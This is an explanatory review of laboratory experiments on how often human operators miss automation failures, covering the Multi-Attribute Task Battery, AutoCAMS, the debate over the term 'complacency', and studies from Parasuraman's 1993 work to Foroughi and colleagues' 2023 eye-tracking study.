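# How often people miss automation failures: experiments with multitask batteries and simulated process plants

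## What the experiments measure

Supervisory monitoring means watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots do this while the autopilot flies, and power station operators do it in the control room. Since the early 1990s, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have set up small versions of this job in the laboratory, made the automation fail on purpose, and counted how often participants missed the failure.

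Before these experiments, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them, because the classic approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate Bainbridge's point that designers bring in an automatic controller because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to check that it works. Researchers can measure how well people do this checking if they are careful about what they count.

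### Malfunctions, automation failures and omissions

In a simple case, a gauge shows an engine's temperature with a pointer that wobbles around the middle of the scale. If the pointer shifts and begins to wobble around a new point, the supervised system has a fault, called a malfunction. A computer program monitors the same gauge and usually detects the shift and resets the pointer, so the operator has nothing to do. Occasionally the program fails to detect the shift. This is an automation failure, and only the operator can then correct the gauge. An operator who notices the shift and presses the right key in time has caught the failure, while one who does not respond in the time allowed has made an omission error.

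Some automation also gives advice, which may be wrong. Following wrong advice is a commission error. An aid that names the fault and proposes a repair can lead to this error, but the program that resets the gauge cannot, because it gives no advice.

Automation reliability is the share of malfunctions that the automation handles correctly. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) scheduled 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. Reliability was 87.5% when the automation caught 14 of them and 56.25% when it caught 9. The operator's detection rate is the share of automation failures that the operator detects. There were two such failures per block at the higher reliability and seven at the lower. The omission probability is one minus the detection rate.

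The omission probability is the chance that the operator misses a malfunction given that the automation has already missed it. Suppose the automation corrects 87.5% of malfunctions, or 14 of the 16 in a block, and the operator catches one of the remaining two. The omission probability is 50%, but only one malfunction in 16, or 6.25%, goes uncorrected. If *r* is the automation's reliability and *p* the omission probability, the share of all malfunctions that nobody corrects is (1 − *r*) × *p*. With a reliability of 99.9% and an operator who misses four failures in five, that share is 8 in 10,000. A high omission probability therefore does not by itself make a system dangerous, and a good record for the whole system is not evidence that the operator would catch a failure.

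When a block contains two failures, one person's score for that block can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so experimenters average over blocks and people. When the automation fails only once in a session, the omission probability is the proportion of participants who missed that failure. Both figures measure how often people miss a failure, but the average over many blocks comes mostly from people who have already had a chance to see the automation fail, while the single-failure figure comes from people who may have had no reason yet to doubt it.

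### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Many of the experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB). *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes it as a benchmark set of tasks analogous to what aircrew do in flight. It runs on a desktop computer, people who have never flown can use it, and the experimenter can assign a task to the person or to the program. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues) presents an Army version that builds on some 30 years of use. The full battery includes a radio task that imitates air traffic control, but Parasuraman and colleagues used only three of the tasks, side by side on one screen.

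In the first task, tracking, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre of its window. In the second, fuel management, the participant keeps two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that bring fuel from several supply tanks. The flow rates vary, and a pump occasionally stops working for 60 seconds. The third task has four gauges for temperature and pressure, each with a constantly moving pointer. In the experiment on missed failures, the participant did the tracking and fuel management manually while the program handled the gauges.

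When a pointer shifted and the program detected it, a red warning light came on above the gauges and the program corrected the fault within four seconds. The participant's keys did nothing during that time. When the program failed to detect a shift, a green "OK" light above the gauges stayed lit, as in normal operation. The only sign of the fault was that the pointer was moving around the wrong position, while the other three pointers also moved. The participant had to notice this and press the key for that gauge, which returned the pointer to the centre and held it still for a second and a half. If the participant had not done so within ten seconds of the start of the fault, the computer cleared it and counted the failure as missed. As Parasuraman and colleagues describe the procedure, the screen did not show participants that they had missed a failure, so they could do poorly for a whole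 session with little reason to suspect it.

Indicators also fail to signal faults outside the laboratory, much like a light that shows "OK" during a fault. At Miami's air traffic control centre in May 1976, radar data processing failed for five minutes, and the "display frozen" warning failed with it. Controllers saw an apparently normal picture, according to a report that Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) reproduce in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*.

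After participants had practiced all three tasks manually for ten minutes, the experimenters told them that the program would now handle the gauges and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. The experimenters also said that the program was not completely reliable and that participants must catch whatever it missed. These requests are in tension. Someone who glanced at the gauges only occasionally was arguably doing as asked, and the number of failures they missed doesn't establish how many glances would have been enough.

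In another experiment in the same 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues relied on participants' reports instead of timed key presses. They let the program run one of the three tasks, built small irregularities into its work (such as a slow drift of the target or a late reaction to a gauge), and asked participants at the end of the block what they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Each task had only six participants, and a low figure could come from forgetting as easily as from not looking. The ten-second rule removes the effect of memory, but it treats a person who reacts after eleven seconds the same as one who never looked up.

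### AutoCAMS

The other task, AutoCAMS, is closer to the work of a process plant. It simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Hockey, Wastell and Sauer developed the original simulation to study how stress affects complex performance, and a group around Dietrich Manzey in Berlin has used modified versions to study automated aids. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a revised version with five subsystems, for oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Each is automatically kept within a target range until a fault occurs. The nine possible faults are all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem and include valves that leak, block or stick open, and sensors that fail.

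When the system detects a fault, a master alarm comes on and a clock starts. An automated aid displays a diagnosis. Some versions also list the steps to take, and the most automated one carries out those steps itself once the operator confirms them. In the other versions, the operator chooses a repair order from a menu and sends it. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator must hold the affected subsystem steady by hand. The warning turns green if the order was right. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator must keep controlling the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is finished.

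The operator can check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the recent past. Each view stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and closes again after ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis for most faults, but the most complex ones also require the operator to intervene in the system and see what happens. The operator must also fit in two side tasks. One is to enter the carbon dioxide level in a log every 60 seconds, and the other is to click a connection symbol as fast as possible whenever it appears, which happens at unpredictable moments about twice a minute.

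In AutoCAMS, people have to click on a tank level to read it, so the log file records what each person looked up, in what order and for how long. Experimenters can therefore measure whether people verified what the automation reported separately from whether they caught its failure, which a count of misses alone can't do. A click shows only that the data were on the screen, and someone can open the right reading and fail to take it in. The MATB gauges are always in view, so recording when people look at them requires an eye tracker.

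The aid can fail by giving no master alarm when a fault occurs, or by giving the alarm but naming the wrong fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested both failures in one experiment. They counted an omission error when the aid gave no alarm and the participant did not switch the system to alarm mode before a reading passed the outer boundary of its target range. They counted a commission error when the participant sent the wrong repair order that the aid had suggested.

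In MATB, "in time" means within ten seconds, while in AutoCAMS it depends on how long the simulated cabin takes to reach a dangerous state. Bahner and colleagues' participants were engineering students who spent a four-hour session on another day practising how to find and manage faults by hand, while the adults in the 1992 MATB experiment had ten minutes of practice. Any comparison of the omission probabilities has to account for these differences.

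### The word "complacency"

Researchers usually discuss missed automation failures as complacency, a term they took from incident reports. On April 15, 1976, NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report hazards confidentially. By mid-July it had received 1,464 reports, and Billings and colleagues were already noting that automation in the air and on the ground had brought human-factors problems whose seriousness might not be fully understood. The system's 1976 coding manual listed complacency as a category. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the manual defined it as self-satisfaction that can make a person less watchful and that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Analysts could apply the label after an incident, working from a written account. In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, called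 for experiments on complacency. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues still described the term as "poorly defined", but they used it to frame their own experiments.

The definition combines a feeling, a belief and a way of behaving. A MATB experiment records that a participant did not press a key, but it does not observe any of these three directly. It records the same miss whether the participant was satisfied with the automation and ignored the gauges, distrusted it but was busy with a failed fuel pump, or looked straight at the pointer without registering that it was off centre.

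Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of what is wrong with such terms. A folk model, in their sense, substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into smaller, measurable parts. It also cannot be falsified, and people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. If the only evidence that operators watching the gauge were complacent is that they missed the pointer, then complacency cannot explain why they missed it, and no miss could count against the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that the field pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. The objection has reached practitioners. *Complacency*, an entry on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, warns that use of the term is "sometimes disputed" and that it can give an illusion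 of understanding. The entry's definition refers to satisfaction with one's own performance, while NASA's manual referred to an assumption about the state of the system, and this inconsistency lends the critics some support.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) as scientific constructs supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and can distinguish them from performance itself. Complacency is closely related to trust but is not one of the three, and the defence seems to apply to it only where an experimenter has measured something besides missed failures.

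The critics overstate the falsification problem a little. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted in 1992 that people would miss more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and the data could have shown otherwise. A critic can answer that this tested how constant reliability affects detection, and that the word "complacency" added nothing to the test. That seems right, but it doesn't change the counts of missed failures, since an omission probability of 50% is measured the same way whatever the operator was thinking.

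Researchers who still use the word "complacency" have since stopped using it to mean self-satisfaction. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains it mainly in terms of attention, and says it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Bahner and colleagues use the word to mean inadequate monitoring or cross-checking of automated functions, a definition based on behaviour rather than feelings. However, judging whether checking was inadequate requires a standard for how much would have been adequate, and a count of missed failures does not provide one.

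## The 1993 experiment on constant and variable reliability

One of the earliest experiments on missed automation failures found little sign that people watch less carefully when a computer helps them. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 university students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. The difficult part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. Half the students compared the altitudes themselves, and the other half had a computer aid that displayed an alert when it found such a pair. The experimenters programmed the aid to miss two of the 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end.

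Students had 90 seconds to respond to each pair. The aid missed two pairs. The 20 students with the aid caught them 35 times out of 40, and the 20 without it caught them 36 times out of 40. All the students' misses came in the last half-hour, so every student caught the first pair, while 15 with the aid and 16 without it caught the second.

The aid made students slower at first. They took 28.2 seconds on average to notice its first failure, twice as long as unaided students took with the same pair, and their times varied much more. By the end of the session the difference had shrunk to about two seconds and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. If the deadline had been 20 seconds instead of 90, the aided students would probably have missed more of the first failures than the unaided students, and the experiment would have looked like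 evidence of poor supervision.

Thackray and Touchstone had expected the opposite, that students would rely on the aid more as the session went on. They suggested that the result might be due to their instructions, which told the students with the aid that catching its misses was an important part of the task. In their experience, students also took such simulations seriously. Both groups gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness afterwards.

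Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a busier setting. According to *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), they thought the radar experiment had found no complacency because its session was relatively short and the students had only one monitoring task. Pilots' incident reports suggested that complacency develops when someone performs many functions at once. The number of tasks is a more likely explanation. Session length is unconvincing because the new experiment also lasted two hours in total, and an effect appeared within about 20 minutes.

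### Langer's hypothesis

Parasuraman and colleagues took their hypothesis from *Mindfulness* (1989), by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Langer used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a view that a person forms on first encountering something and doesn't reconsider. In a passage that Prinzel quotes, she describes how people accept information uncritically, perhaps because it is irrelevant at the time. The impression "settles unobtrusively into our minds", and most people don't re-examine it when it becomes relevant. Encountering the same thing again in the same form strengthens the impression. Langer listed routine, repetition and extremes of workload among the conditions that produce such commitments, and Parasuraman and colleagues noted in their 1992 technical report that all of these can occur in an automated cockpit.

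The researchers predicted that people would catch more failures when the reliability of the program monitoring the gauges varied between blocks of a session than when it stayed constant. They reasoned that if the program performs equally well in every block, the person supervising it soon decides how good it is and stops checking. If it does well in one block and badly in the next, the person cannot form a stable impression of it and keeps checking the gauges. The researchers expected both groups to start at the same level and the difference between them to grow gradually.

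Taken literally, the hypothesis is about how consistent a program is, not how good it is, so a consistently mediocre program should reduce people's vigilance as much as a consistently good one. The researchers do not seem to have expected this, since they called it somewhat surprising when they found no difference between the two.

### Four schedules of failure

The 1992 report gives a detailed account of what is evidently the first of the two experiments in the 1993 article. It used the MATB arrangement of tracking and fuel management by hand, with a program handling the gauges. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, completed four sessions of three ten-minute blocks each. Under constant reliability, the program caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block. Under variable reliability, the number alternated from one block to the next. With the participants divided evenly, six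 people followed each schedule:

| Schedule | Malfunctions the program caught per block | Failures per block | Failures in blocks 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 9 (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Variable, starting high | 14, then 9, alternating | 2, then 7 | 45 |
| Variable, starting low | 9, then 14, alternating | 7, then 2 | 45 |

This arrangement gave the two main groups, constant reliability and variable reliability, the same number of failures in each of the first ten blocks. Each group had 12 people. In any of those blocks, half of each group had two failures to catch and the other half had seven, for a total of 54 per group. The average reliability of the programs was also the same in both groups, about 72%. The groups differed in whether each person's program changed from block to block.

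During the manual practice, the experimenters asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention and told them afterwards how they had done. Both groups detected most gauge malfunctions during this practice, so poor eyesight or confusion about the task can't explain the later results.

In blocks 11 and 12, the experimenters switched the program off to simulate a catastrophic failure, so the participant had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block. Until then, a red light had come on nine or 14 times a block as the program caught malfunctions, but now it stayed dark. A participant watching that light could have worked out within a few minutes that the program had stopped.

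### What participants caught and missed

On average, participants detected 82% of the failures under variable reliability and missed 18%. Under constant reliability, they detected 33% and missed 67%. At these rates, someone would have missed about eight of the 45 failures in the first ten blocks on a variable schedule, and about 47 of 70 on the constant low schedule.

The difference in detection between the two groups was not statistically significant in the first block, but it was in each of the next 11. Detection in the variable group rose above 80% after the fourth block, while detection in the constant group remained low. The gap grew over the session, as the researchers had predicted.

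The 11 significant results are not fully independent, because they come from the same 24 people. If the constant group happened to include several people who rarely looked at the gauges, they would have lowered its score in every block. The practice scores make this less likely but do not rule it out, because someone may watch the gauges carefully when responsible for them and stop when a program takes over.

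The speed of the effect also fits the hypothesis imperfectly. In the first block, nobody's program had changed yet, so any difference between the groups must have come from chance or from the people in them. By the second block, the variable group had experienced one change, and the difference was already significant. One change seems like little to counter an attitude that supposedly builds up through routine and repetition. But under Langer's idea, people can also form a fixed view almost at once, and ten minutes of steady performance may have been enough for the constant group to do so.

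Accounts of the experiment differ on some details. Parasuraman and colleagues gave the low reliability as 56.25% in 1992, and Prinzel gives the same figure, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives a different one. The technical report shows a significant difference from the second block, which began after ten minutes, while the abstract of the 1993 article places the effect after about 20 minutes. The two may describe the same data, since the second block ended at 20 minutes, but they would lead readers to different conclusions about how long good supervision lasts. Neither discrepancy affects the large gap between the groups.

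When the program stopped completely, people in the constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level. They may still have believed the program was handling the gauges, as Langer's idea would suggest. Or they may have noticed that it had stopped but needed time to fit the gauges back into a routine built around the other two tasks. The variable group had been catching most failures all along and had less to change.

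### Why low reliability did not make people more careful

The researchers found no significant difference between people whose program caught 87.5% of malfunctions and people whose program caught 56.25%. This seems odd at first, because people would have plenty of reason to watch a program that misses seven malfunctions every ten minutes.

The display may explain part of this, because the red light drew attention only to the program's successes. Someone who rarely looked at the pointers would have seen many successes and few failures, whatever the program's reliability. The low-reliability program did produce fewer red lights, but a participant who didn't know how many malfunctions to expect could not tell that nine detections was a poor result.

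However, each constant level had only six people, so the lack of a significant difference between the groups does not show that the level of reliability has no effect.

Half of the people under constant reliability scored zero on at least one block. Chance alone would produce many such scores, so they are weak evidence that these people had stopped watching altogether. If a person has a one-in-three chance of catching any given failure, the probability of missing both failures in a two-failure block is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. Over ten such blocks, the person is almost certain to score zero at least once. With seven failures per block, the probability of missing all of them is about 6%, and the probability of at least one zero in ten blocks is about 45%. If everyone in the constant group had the same one-in-three chance, about nine of the 12 would have scored zero at least once.

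The actual number was lower than that, which may mean that some people caught most failures and others caught very few. Either way, one can infer almost nothing about a person from a score of zero on a block with only two failures.

### The gauges as the only task

In their second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks, so people only had to supervise the program that handled the gauges. They detected nearly all of its failures, whether its reliability was constant or variable. The two experiments had 40 participants in total, so this one had 16 if the other had 24.

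This result shows that participants could see the pointer shifts and respond within ten seconds. It also fits the radar experiment, in which students with a single task caught most of the aid's failures. But scores were so close to perfect that the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of constant reliability. Participants may have formed the same fixed view of the program and still caught its failures because they had nothing else to look at.

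Removing the other tasks also removed the instruction to concentrate on them, so the comparison mixes the effect of having more tasks with the effect of being told that those tasks matter more.

The other experiment in the 1992 report, on handing tasks back and forth between person and program, provides separate evidence that other tasks can interfere with watching the gauges, even when nobody is relying on a program to watch them. When a program took over either tracking or fuel management, participants monitoring the gauges by hand responded to malfunctions faster than when they had to do all three tasks. They probably detected more malfunctions too, although the improvement in accuracy fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The benefit faded with practice, as people partly learned to cope with the other tasks.

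Task load cannot explain the whole result of the main experiment, though. The variable group also had two manual tasks and the same instructions, yet it caught 82% of the failures. Competing tasks seem to have made it possible, but not inevitable, for constant reliability to impair monitoring.

### Other explanations

Parasuraman and colleagues considered several explanations other than complacency for the difference between the groups. Reaction times were similar in the two groups, which suggests that the people who detected more failures were not just taking longer to decide. People also tend to detect a signal more often when it is common, but the researchers dismissed this explanation because the high and low constant levels produced similar results. The number of failures in each schedule is stronger evidence against it. People on the constant low schedule met 70 failures in the first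 ten blocks, against 45 for people on a variable schedule, and still detected a smaller share.

The researchers also checked whether the variable group had caught more failures by neglecting its other work, and found no significant differences in tracking or fuel management. This is reasonable evidence against a large shift of effort, but it may not rule out a small one. In the other 1992 experiment, fuel scores varied so much between people that even automating another task produced no significant improvement. If fuel scores varied as much here, a few extra glances at the gauges could have made fuel management slightly worse without producing a significant difference.

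Each missed malfunction lasted ten seconds. If a person looked at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognised a shifted pointer, a look every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the malfunctions, and a look every 12 seconds would catch about 82%. These intervals are only illustrative, because real glances are less regular and the person also needs time to press a key. But they show that someone who detected 33% of the malfunctions had not necessarily ignored the gauges. The experimenters had told participants to focus on two other tasks, so participants may have thought that checking the gauges twice a minute was quite diligent.

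Everyone received the same instruction, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between the groups. It does affect how far the 67% omission probability applies elsewhere. Thackray and Touchstone told their participants that backing up the automation was important, and they missed 12.5% of its failures. But their radar experiment also had only one task and a deadline nine times as long, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference came from the instructions. An experiment that kept all three MATB tasks but told participants to prioritize the gauges would test the effect of the instructions more directly.

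The finding also does not establish Langer's explanation for it. Detection was better when reliability changed from block to block, but in the 1992 report the researchers gave no measure of what participants believed about the program or when they formed those beliefs. Participants may not even have known that reliability was alternating, since nobody told them and the display did not reveal their misses. They could have noticed it from the failures they caught or from the change in how often the red light came on.

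A simpler explanation is that a sudden run of failures attracts attention. Someone used to two failures per block who then meets seven is likely to notice at least one, and may watch more closely afterwards. This would help the variable group even if nobody formed a premature commitment. It would also explain why the constant low schedule did not help, since people on it met seven failures in every block and never experienced an increase. However, half of the variable group began with seven failures and then went down to two, so a sudden increase could not have helped them until the third block. The experiment used only one pattern of variation, a strict alternation every ten minutes, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Later experimenters tested the effect again with other designs.

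*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) looked at differences between participants. In this study, 24 people without pilot training did the same three tasks under constant or variable reliability, and they again detected significantly fewer failures when reliability was constant. The number of people and the design match the 1992 experiment so closely that the two may share participants, so counting them as separate confirmations would be unwise.

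Participants in this analysis filled in a questionnaire designed to measure their potential for complacency. Among those with high scores, people with still higher scores tended to detect fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.42. This would be expected if attitudes to automation matter, but the evidence is weak. If the high scorers were half the sample, the correlation is based on only 12 people, and chance could easily produce one of that size. Singh also found that people who felt more energetic detected more failures at first under constant reliability. This is hard to explain by beliefs about the program alone, because it suggests that alertness also affected who kept watching.

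Performance by the person and the program together was also better in the variable group, especially after the program stopped. The researchers took this to suggest that complacency could limit how well a person and program together cope with a total failure of the program, even if its reliability had been between 99% and 100%. This is plausible, but it goes well beyond the conditions they tested. Their most reliable program still failed twice every ten minutes, which gave participants 20 chances to discover its weakness before it stopped. At 99% reliability and the same rate of malfunctions, a participant would see about one failure an hour.

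## Experiments with only one or two failures in a session

The programs in the 1993 experiment failed far more often than any airline would accept from an autopilot. The better one missed 12 malfunctions an hour, and the worse one missed 42. These frequent failures gave participants good reason to distrust the program, so they may have monitored it more carefully than they would a system that almost never fails. But a rare failure might stand out more after a long stretch of normal operation, in which case people would catch failures more reliably than the experiment suggests.

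Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, cut the number of failures to one per session. They divided 36 students into three groups of 12 and gave each student five minutes of manual practice, then two 30-minute sessions. One group did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while supervising the program that handled the gauges. The second only supervised the gauges. The third did a simple visual task that also had a single event to catch. The failure came early in some sessions and late in others.

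| Group | Detected in manual practice | Detected in the 30-minute sessions | Approximate count in the 30-minute sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | 83% | 58% | 14 of 24 |
| Gauges only | 100% | 88% | 21 of 24 |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% | 10 of 24 |

The counts follow from the percentages, since 12 people with one failure in each of two sessions had only 24 chances in total. If those chances were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the three-task group would be about 39% to 76%. It should probably be wider, because two results from the same person tend to be similar.

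The three-task and gauges-only groups differed by seven failures, which is hard to explain by chance alone. This difference agrees with the 1993 finding that people catch most failures when they have nothing else to do. The three-task and simple-task groups differed by only four failures, which is too few to establish which group did worse.

Still, competing tasks can't easily explain the misses in the simple task. These students had less to do than anyone else and missed more than half of the events. Psychologists who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, would say that a dull display with nothing happening on it does not hold a person's attention. The gauges moved all the time, which may have kept people looking. The event in the simple task may also have been harder to see, since some students missed it even in practice. But the three-task group had the same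 practice score, so this difficulty probably doesn't account for all of the later misses.

With three tasks, the omission probability was 42%, compared with 67% in the constant-reliability group of 1993, where failures were at least six times as frequent. If rarer failures were easier to miss, one would expect the opposite. The two experiments had different participants and small groups, so the comparison is weak evidence that rarity helps. It does suggest that the high omission probability of 1993 was not simply due to an unusually bad program, and that making the program much better does not automatically push the omission probability towards 100%.

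### The manual practice as a baseline

All three groups did worse in the main sessions than in practice, by 25 percentage points in the three-task group. The drop could reflect handing the gauges to a program, watching for longer, or both, because the sessions lasted 30 minutes and the practice block lasted five.

The comparison between practice and the main sessions is also affected by how often events occurred. A five-minute practice block with anything to detect had at least one event in five minutes, while the main sessions had one failure in 30. People tend to detect a larger share of events when they are frequent. During practice, participants had also just learned the task and knew that the experimenters were about to judge whether the training had worked.

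The fair comparison would be a group that watched the gauges by hand for 30 minutes with one malfunction to find. The unaided students in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment came close to this, and they caught fewer late conflicts than early ones. Some of the drop that Molloy and Parasuraman observed would therefore probably have occurred without automation, but their design cannot show how much.

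The number of practice misses that Molloy and Parasuraman give in their text also does not match their percentages. If each student had one malfunction to find in practice, 83% would mean that two students in a group of 12 missed it, and one student more or less would change the figure by eight points. The discrepancy is unlikely to reverse the drop in the three-task or simple-task group, but it could matter for the gauges-only group, whose drop from 100% to 88% amounts to about three missed failures in 24.

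None of this affects the detection rates in the main sessions. A reader can use the 58% to estimate how often a supervisor misses a single failure without working out how much the program contributed to the misses. But deciding whether to automate the task at all requires a baseline, and the five-minute practice block is not a good one.

### Late failures and second failures

In two of the three groups, students caught fewer of the late failures than of the early ones. Researchers call this decline a vigilance decrement. It was already well known from tasks in which people watch for many faint signals over a long period, and Molloy and Parasuraman showed that it can also occur when a half-hour session contains only one failure.

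Each group had 24 chances to catch a failure. If the experimenters balanced the order, each early or late percentage is based on only about 12 of them, so the size of the decline is very uncertain. The gauges-only group missed only about three failures, so any change over time in that group depends on one or two people.

The decline has at least two possible causes. People may tire of watching, or they may learn over 20 or 25 uneventful minutes that they can rely on the program. Fatigue would affect people who monitor the gauges manually as much as those who supervise a program, while learned reliance would affect only the supervisors. The results from the unaided radar students suggest that fatigue, or something like it, is part of the cause.

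The 58% omission rate is also harder to interpret because each student had two sessions. By the second session, students who had caught the first failure knew that the program could fail, but those who had missed it did not, unless the experimenters or the display had revealed the miss. The 58% is therefore an average over students meeting their first failure and students who already had some experience of one, and the omission probability may differ between these groups.

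The average also doesn't show how the misses were spread among the students. If all 12 students in the three-task group had the same 58% chance of catching each failure, about four would catch both, six would catch one, and two would catch neither. The average would be the same if seven students caught both failures and five caught neither. In the second case, an employer might choose or train operators differently, but that would be of little use in the first.

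Experiments with one failure per session need many people because each person provides only a single yes or no. In the 1993 experiment, each person on a variable schedule had 45 chances to catch a failure before the program stopped. Experimenters cannot repeat a single-failure test on the same person, who is no longer naive. They need about 96 people to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. Groups of 12 can reveal only large effects.

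One failure in half an hour is also far more than most real operators see. If a system fails once in a thousand hours, experimenters would have to run about 2,000 half-hour sessions for each failure, so they instead include one in every participant's session. This imitates the surprise of a failure after a period without any, but the period lasts minutes rather than the years a real operator may go without one.

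### More reliable systems, harder displays and repeated sessions

Varying reliability within one experiment is a better way to find out whether it matters. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) did this in two experiments, reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants controlled a flight task by hand and monitored several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how much thought the displays required. They also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

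People monitored worse as the system became more reliable, and their monitoring was severely impaired at levels of reliability the researchers considered realistic. In the 1993 experiment, the level of reliability had made no significant difference. The two findings are compatible, because both of the 1993 programs failed so often that a careful user would have distrusted either, and reliability may affect monitoring only when failures are rare.

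However, higher reliability both gives people grounds to trust the system and makes failures rarer. People may catch a smaller share of rare events than of common ones even if they have no opinion about the system. To separate the two effects, later researchers told participants to expect a level of reliability that they never experienced.

Bailey and Scerbo also found that people did worse on displays that demanded more thought. This seems to contradict Molloy and Parasuraman, whose students did better on the moving gauges than on the simple visual task. But the students with the simple task had nothing else to do, while all of Bailey and Scerbo's participants had an aircraft to control. A more demanding display can hold a bored person's attention but overload a busy person. How hard a display is to monitor therefore depends partly on what else the operator is doing, so testing a new display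 on its own may give a misleadingly good result.

Bailey's 2004 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, apparently describes the same two experiments. It ranks the complexity of the monitoring task among the most important influences on performance. The dissertation reports the single-failure test in the second experiment only, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes it to both, so it would be safer to count the test as one result.

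Monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system, although the variable-reliability group of 1993 had improved over its first few blocks. In Bailey's account, the decline continued for highly reliable systems and was worst on the demanding displays. Tiredness is a less obvious explanation here than within a single half-hour session, because people can recover between sessions, while a habit of not checking can carry over. This would be a concern in workplaces, where operators have far more experience than three laboratory sessions provide. But three sessions can't show whether the decline soon levels off or continues for months.

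The experiments also measured trust. As the system became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well. Bailey adds that people who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were poorer monitors overall.

These results seem to support the idea that people miss failures because they trust the automation too much, but they also fit other explanations. Reliability could raise trust and separately make failures harder to catch, without trust having any effect on detection. The differences between individuals are more relevant, since they suggest that trust is associated with poor monitoring even apart from reliability. But poor monitoring may cause the high trust, because a person who never notices a failure has good reason to report that they trust the system.

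### One miss and one false alarm

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, found evidence for that reverse direction. They had 73 people supervise an automated system for 40 minutes as it worked on three search feeds. The system made only two mistakes. It missed one thing it should have reported, and it raised one false alarm. The experimenters recorded participants' eye movements and asked how much they trusted the system.

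Only 34% of participants, about 25 people, identified the miss, so the omission probability was 66% (95% confidence interval roughly 54% to 76%). About twice as many, 67%, identified the false alarm.

One reason for the difference is probably that a false alarm tells people where and when to look, so they only have to judge whether the report is right. To catch a miss, they have to be looking at the right feed already. In a way, this makes the 67% more troubling than the 34%, because about 24 people did not correctly identify an error to which the system had drawn their attention. Some of them may have believed the report. Others may have doubted it but not acted, or not taken it in at all.

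All participants used the same system with the same two failures. Trust ratings fell among those who detected the failures and rose among those who did not.

If trust also makes people check less, a person who misses a failure will trust the system more, check it less and be more likely to miss the next one. Foroughi and colleagues established that missing a failure increases trust, but with two errors per person they could hardly test whether trust then reduces checking, and their design does not establish that it does. Their finding does suggest that telling operators afterwards about failures they missed could be a simple remedy. In an actual control room, however, a person or another system would have to detect the failure first, and the failures that matter most may be those that go undetected.

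In the eye-movement data, people who detected the false alarm scanned the display in a more complex pattern than those who did not. People who detected the failures also looked at the central feed more often and for longer. The more complex scanning may be partly a result of detecting the error, because the researchers measured it over the two minutes centred on the failure, and about half of that period came after it. Someone who has just spotted a mistake will probably look back at it and check the other feeds.

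The researchers recommend systems that measure an operator's state in real time and offer help suited to that person. Such a system would need to detect poor scanning before a failure, so a pattern that appears only once the operator has noticed the problem would be useless for this purpose.

The 34% is also much lower than the 88% that Molloy and Parasuraman found when students only supervised gauges. Foroughi and colleagues' participants had no tracking or fuel task, but they had to divide their attention among three feeds. Their sessions were also ten minutes longer, and they were watching for something different. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Taking away an operator's other work does not guarantee that the operator will catch a rare failure, despite the nearly perfect scores in the single-task experiment of 1993.

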